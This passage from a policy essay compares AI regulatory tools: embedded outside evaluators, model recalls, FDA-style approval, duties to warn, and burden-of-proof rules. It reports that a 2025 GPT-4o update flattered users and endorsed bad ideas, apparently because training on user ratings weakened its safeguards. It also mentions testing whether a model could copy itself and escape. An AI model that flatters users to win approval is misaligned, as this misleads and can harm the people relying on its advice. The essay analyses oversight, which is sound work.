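Two developers have given outside testers access without any legal reward for doing so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

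OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The first results show both the value and the limits of this access. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Outsiders could hardly have found this out without such access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore lack much of the evidence they would need to check METR's conclusion.

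Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't choose them or ask them to leave. Embedded evaluators can see what happens before a sale, which an annual audit might miss, but they can't order a developer to change anything. Ball's certifiers would have more power but might know less. A legislature could combine the two approaches by making access for embedded evaluators a condition of certification and letting the government, not the developer, decide which redactions are necessary.

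### Withdrawing a model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. Two days later it changed the model's hidden instructions as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable during the switch. Recalls of physical goods already in people's homes are rarely completed nearly as quickly.

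The hard part was noticing the problem. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had passed its automated tests and that users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened its safeguards against flattery. Complaints after the release revealed the flattery.

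A rollback also works only if the earlier version was safe. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so OpenAI restored something close to the version his parents call defective. The rollback also did not help anyone who had already acted on the flattering model's advice.

No company can withdraw a model whose weights it has released, because it does not control the copies.

The United States lacks an agency that can both order the withdrawal of a hosted model and check its replacement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *16 CFR Part 1115* (2018) includes refunds among the remedies for ordinary goods, but a refund doesn't help someone who uses a chatbot for free, so an AI version of the rule would have to focus on repair. The European Commission has had the power to recall general-purpose models since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the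 Code of Practice* (2025). The American government forced a withdrawal in June 2026, but it acted under export law and without a published safety standard.

### What AI can borrow from drug approval

Approval before sale is the most powerful tool in the table and the hardest to transfer to AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and other experts to study it (*FDA for AI*, 2024). The full study, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency and calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor.

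The study found that the FDA's method transfers best to particular applications of AI, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and whether it works. The second check is easy to overlook, but regulators need it to weigh a product's benefits against its risks. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, could pass a safety review by treating every group equally and still choose no better than chance.

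The study also describes approval as a useful source of knowledge, because a company that cannot sell a drug without evidence has to do the research. Sharkey makes a similar claim about lawsuits, but approval produces the evidence before patients take the drug. AI Now thinks that even a duty to document models and their training data would be a large improvement, partly because investigators could use the records after something went wrong.

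Several features of drug regulation do not transfer well:

- Nobody can list in advance all the harms a general model might cause, so AI Now suggests that financial regulation, with its attention to systemic risk, may be a better guide.
- The FDA controls a clear gate to the market, while AI companies have no equivalent gate to pass through.
- Doctors and health insurers can reject a poor drug that the FDA has approved, but AI has few such intermediaries.
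- The people who buy an AI system, such as employers, are often not the people it affects.

The FDA's weaknesses might carry over to AI regulation too. Approval is expensive, which favours large companies, and the agency relies on fees from the industry it regulates. New York will also charge large developers to cover the cost of its new AI office. This arrangement is safer if the developers have no say over the office's budget.

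The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) was more willing to apply the FDA's approach to foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products. The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because a regulator can test a model for a few dangerous abilities without proving that it is safe for every use. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, he gave the example of testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. But a test like that would need to happen before the developer used the model internally, so an approval rule tied to a sale would apply too late.

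Critics of licensing, such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, expect it to cause stagnation. That objection is serious for a general chatbot that developers update every few weeks. It is weaker for a tool that diagnoses strokes or recommends whether to take a child into care, because a few months' delay may do less harm than widespread use of a faulty tool.

### Warnings, later duties and the burden of proof

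Warnings are the weakest tool for protecting ordinary users. A person with delusions will struggle to heed a note saying that AI makes mistakes, and a bystander never sees it. Warnings are more useful between businesses. If a developer learns that its model often invents drug doses, it can tell the pharmacies that use the model, and they can add a check.

American law already supports that kind of warning in some cases. Drug companies must revise their labels as soon as there is reasonable evidence linking a drug to a serious hazard. Sharkey notes that the 1998 *Restatement* also recognises a duty to warn about some dangers that emerge after other products are sold. Her AI example is an image generator whose developer discovers that people are training it further on child abuse material. The developer might then have to warn others or build safeguards, even though it did not add the material.

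Duties after sale suit hosted AI well because the developer can see problems and fix them at once. But they can reduce users' privacy, since looking for dangerous conversations means scanning everyone's. Ball also points out that developers usually cannot monitor models people run on their own computers. A sensible duty would therefore depend on how much control the developer has kept.

Shifting the burden of proof is useful wherever the company holds the evidence. The EU's presumptions shift it in favour of injured people, while Ball's presumption would favour the developer. The burden can also shift when nobody has been injured. Under SB 53, an employee who claims that a developer punished her for reporting a danger must first show that her report contributed to the decision. The developer must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Legislators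 could similarly require a developer to show that its controls work before it uses a powerful new model internally, much as drug approval requires a company to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it.

### Keep the model, add to it or drop it

Sharkey would keep the whole product model, with both review before sale and liability afterwards. These tools strengthen each other, because incident reports can give injured people evidence and lawsuits can expose dangers that companies failed to report.

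Others would keep product law for injured users and add developer-level rules for dangers inside laboratories. The Future of Life Institute's two bills roughly follow this approach. It fits the table well, because protecting a companion app's users takes different tools from preventing the theft of model weights. But it also adds complexity, and Leicht complains that the EU's AI Act already subjects the same systems to overlapping general, risk-based and sector-specific requirements.

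Leicht would drop the product model, mainly because of his objections about trade-offs, autonomous agents and cumulative harm. He adds that even without those problems, product regulation would use up limited political support for AI rules. He fears that it would either succeed and lead to "a technological revolution, supervised by Ernst & Young", or fail and waste reformers' best chance. He prefers transparency duties, rules for the companies that build the most capable models, and well-designed private governance, and accepts that this means tolerating some preventable harm in the near future. His proposal keeps more of the product model than his title suggests, since private certification has its roots in product safety.

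The record so far only partly backs his argument about political support. California and New York both passed developer-level laws while the AI LEAD Act sat in committee, so product bills have not obviously crowded out such laws. Injury lawyers and parents' groups probably would not have campaigned for rules on model theft anyway.

His worry is more convincing when applied to Congress, where one bargain could settle what every state may do. In its December 2025 order, the White House promised to leave state child safety laws alone while targeting other state AI laws. A similar federal bill could protect children from chatbots but abolish the duties that states impose on frontier developers. This matters to reformers who can win only one concession, because families can already sue for negligence without a new law, while the main American duties to report dangers inside laboratories come from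 the state laws that such a bill would abolish.
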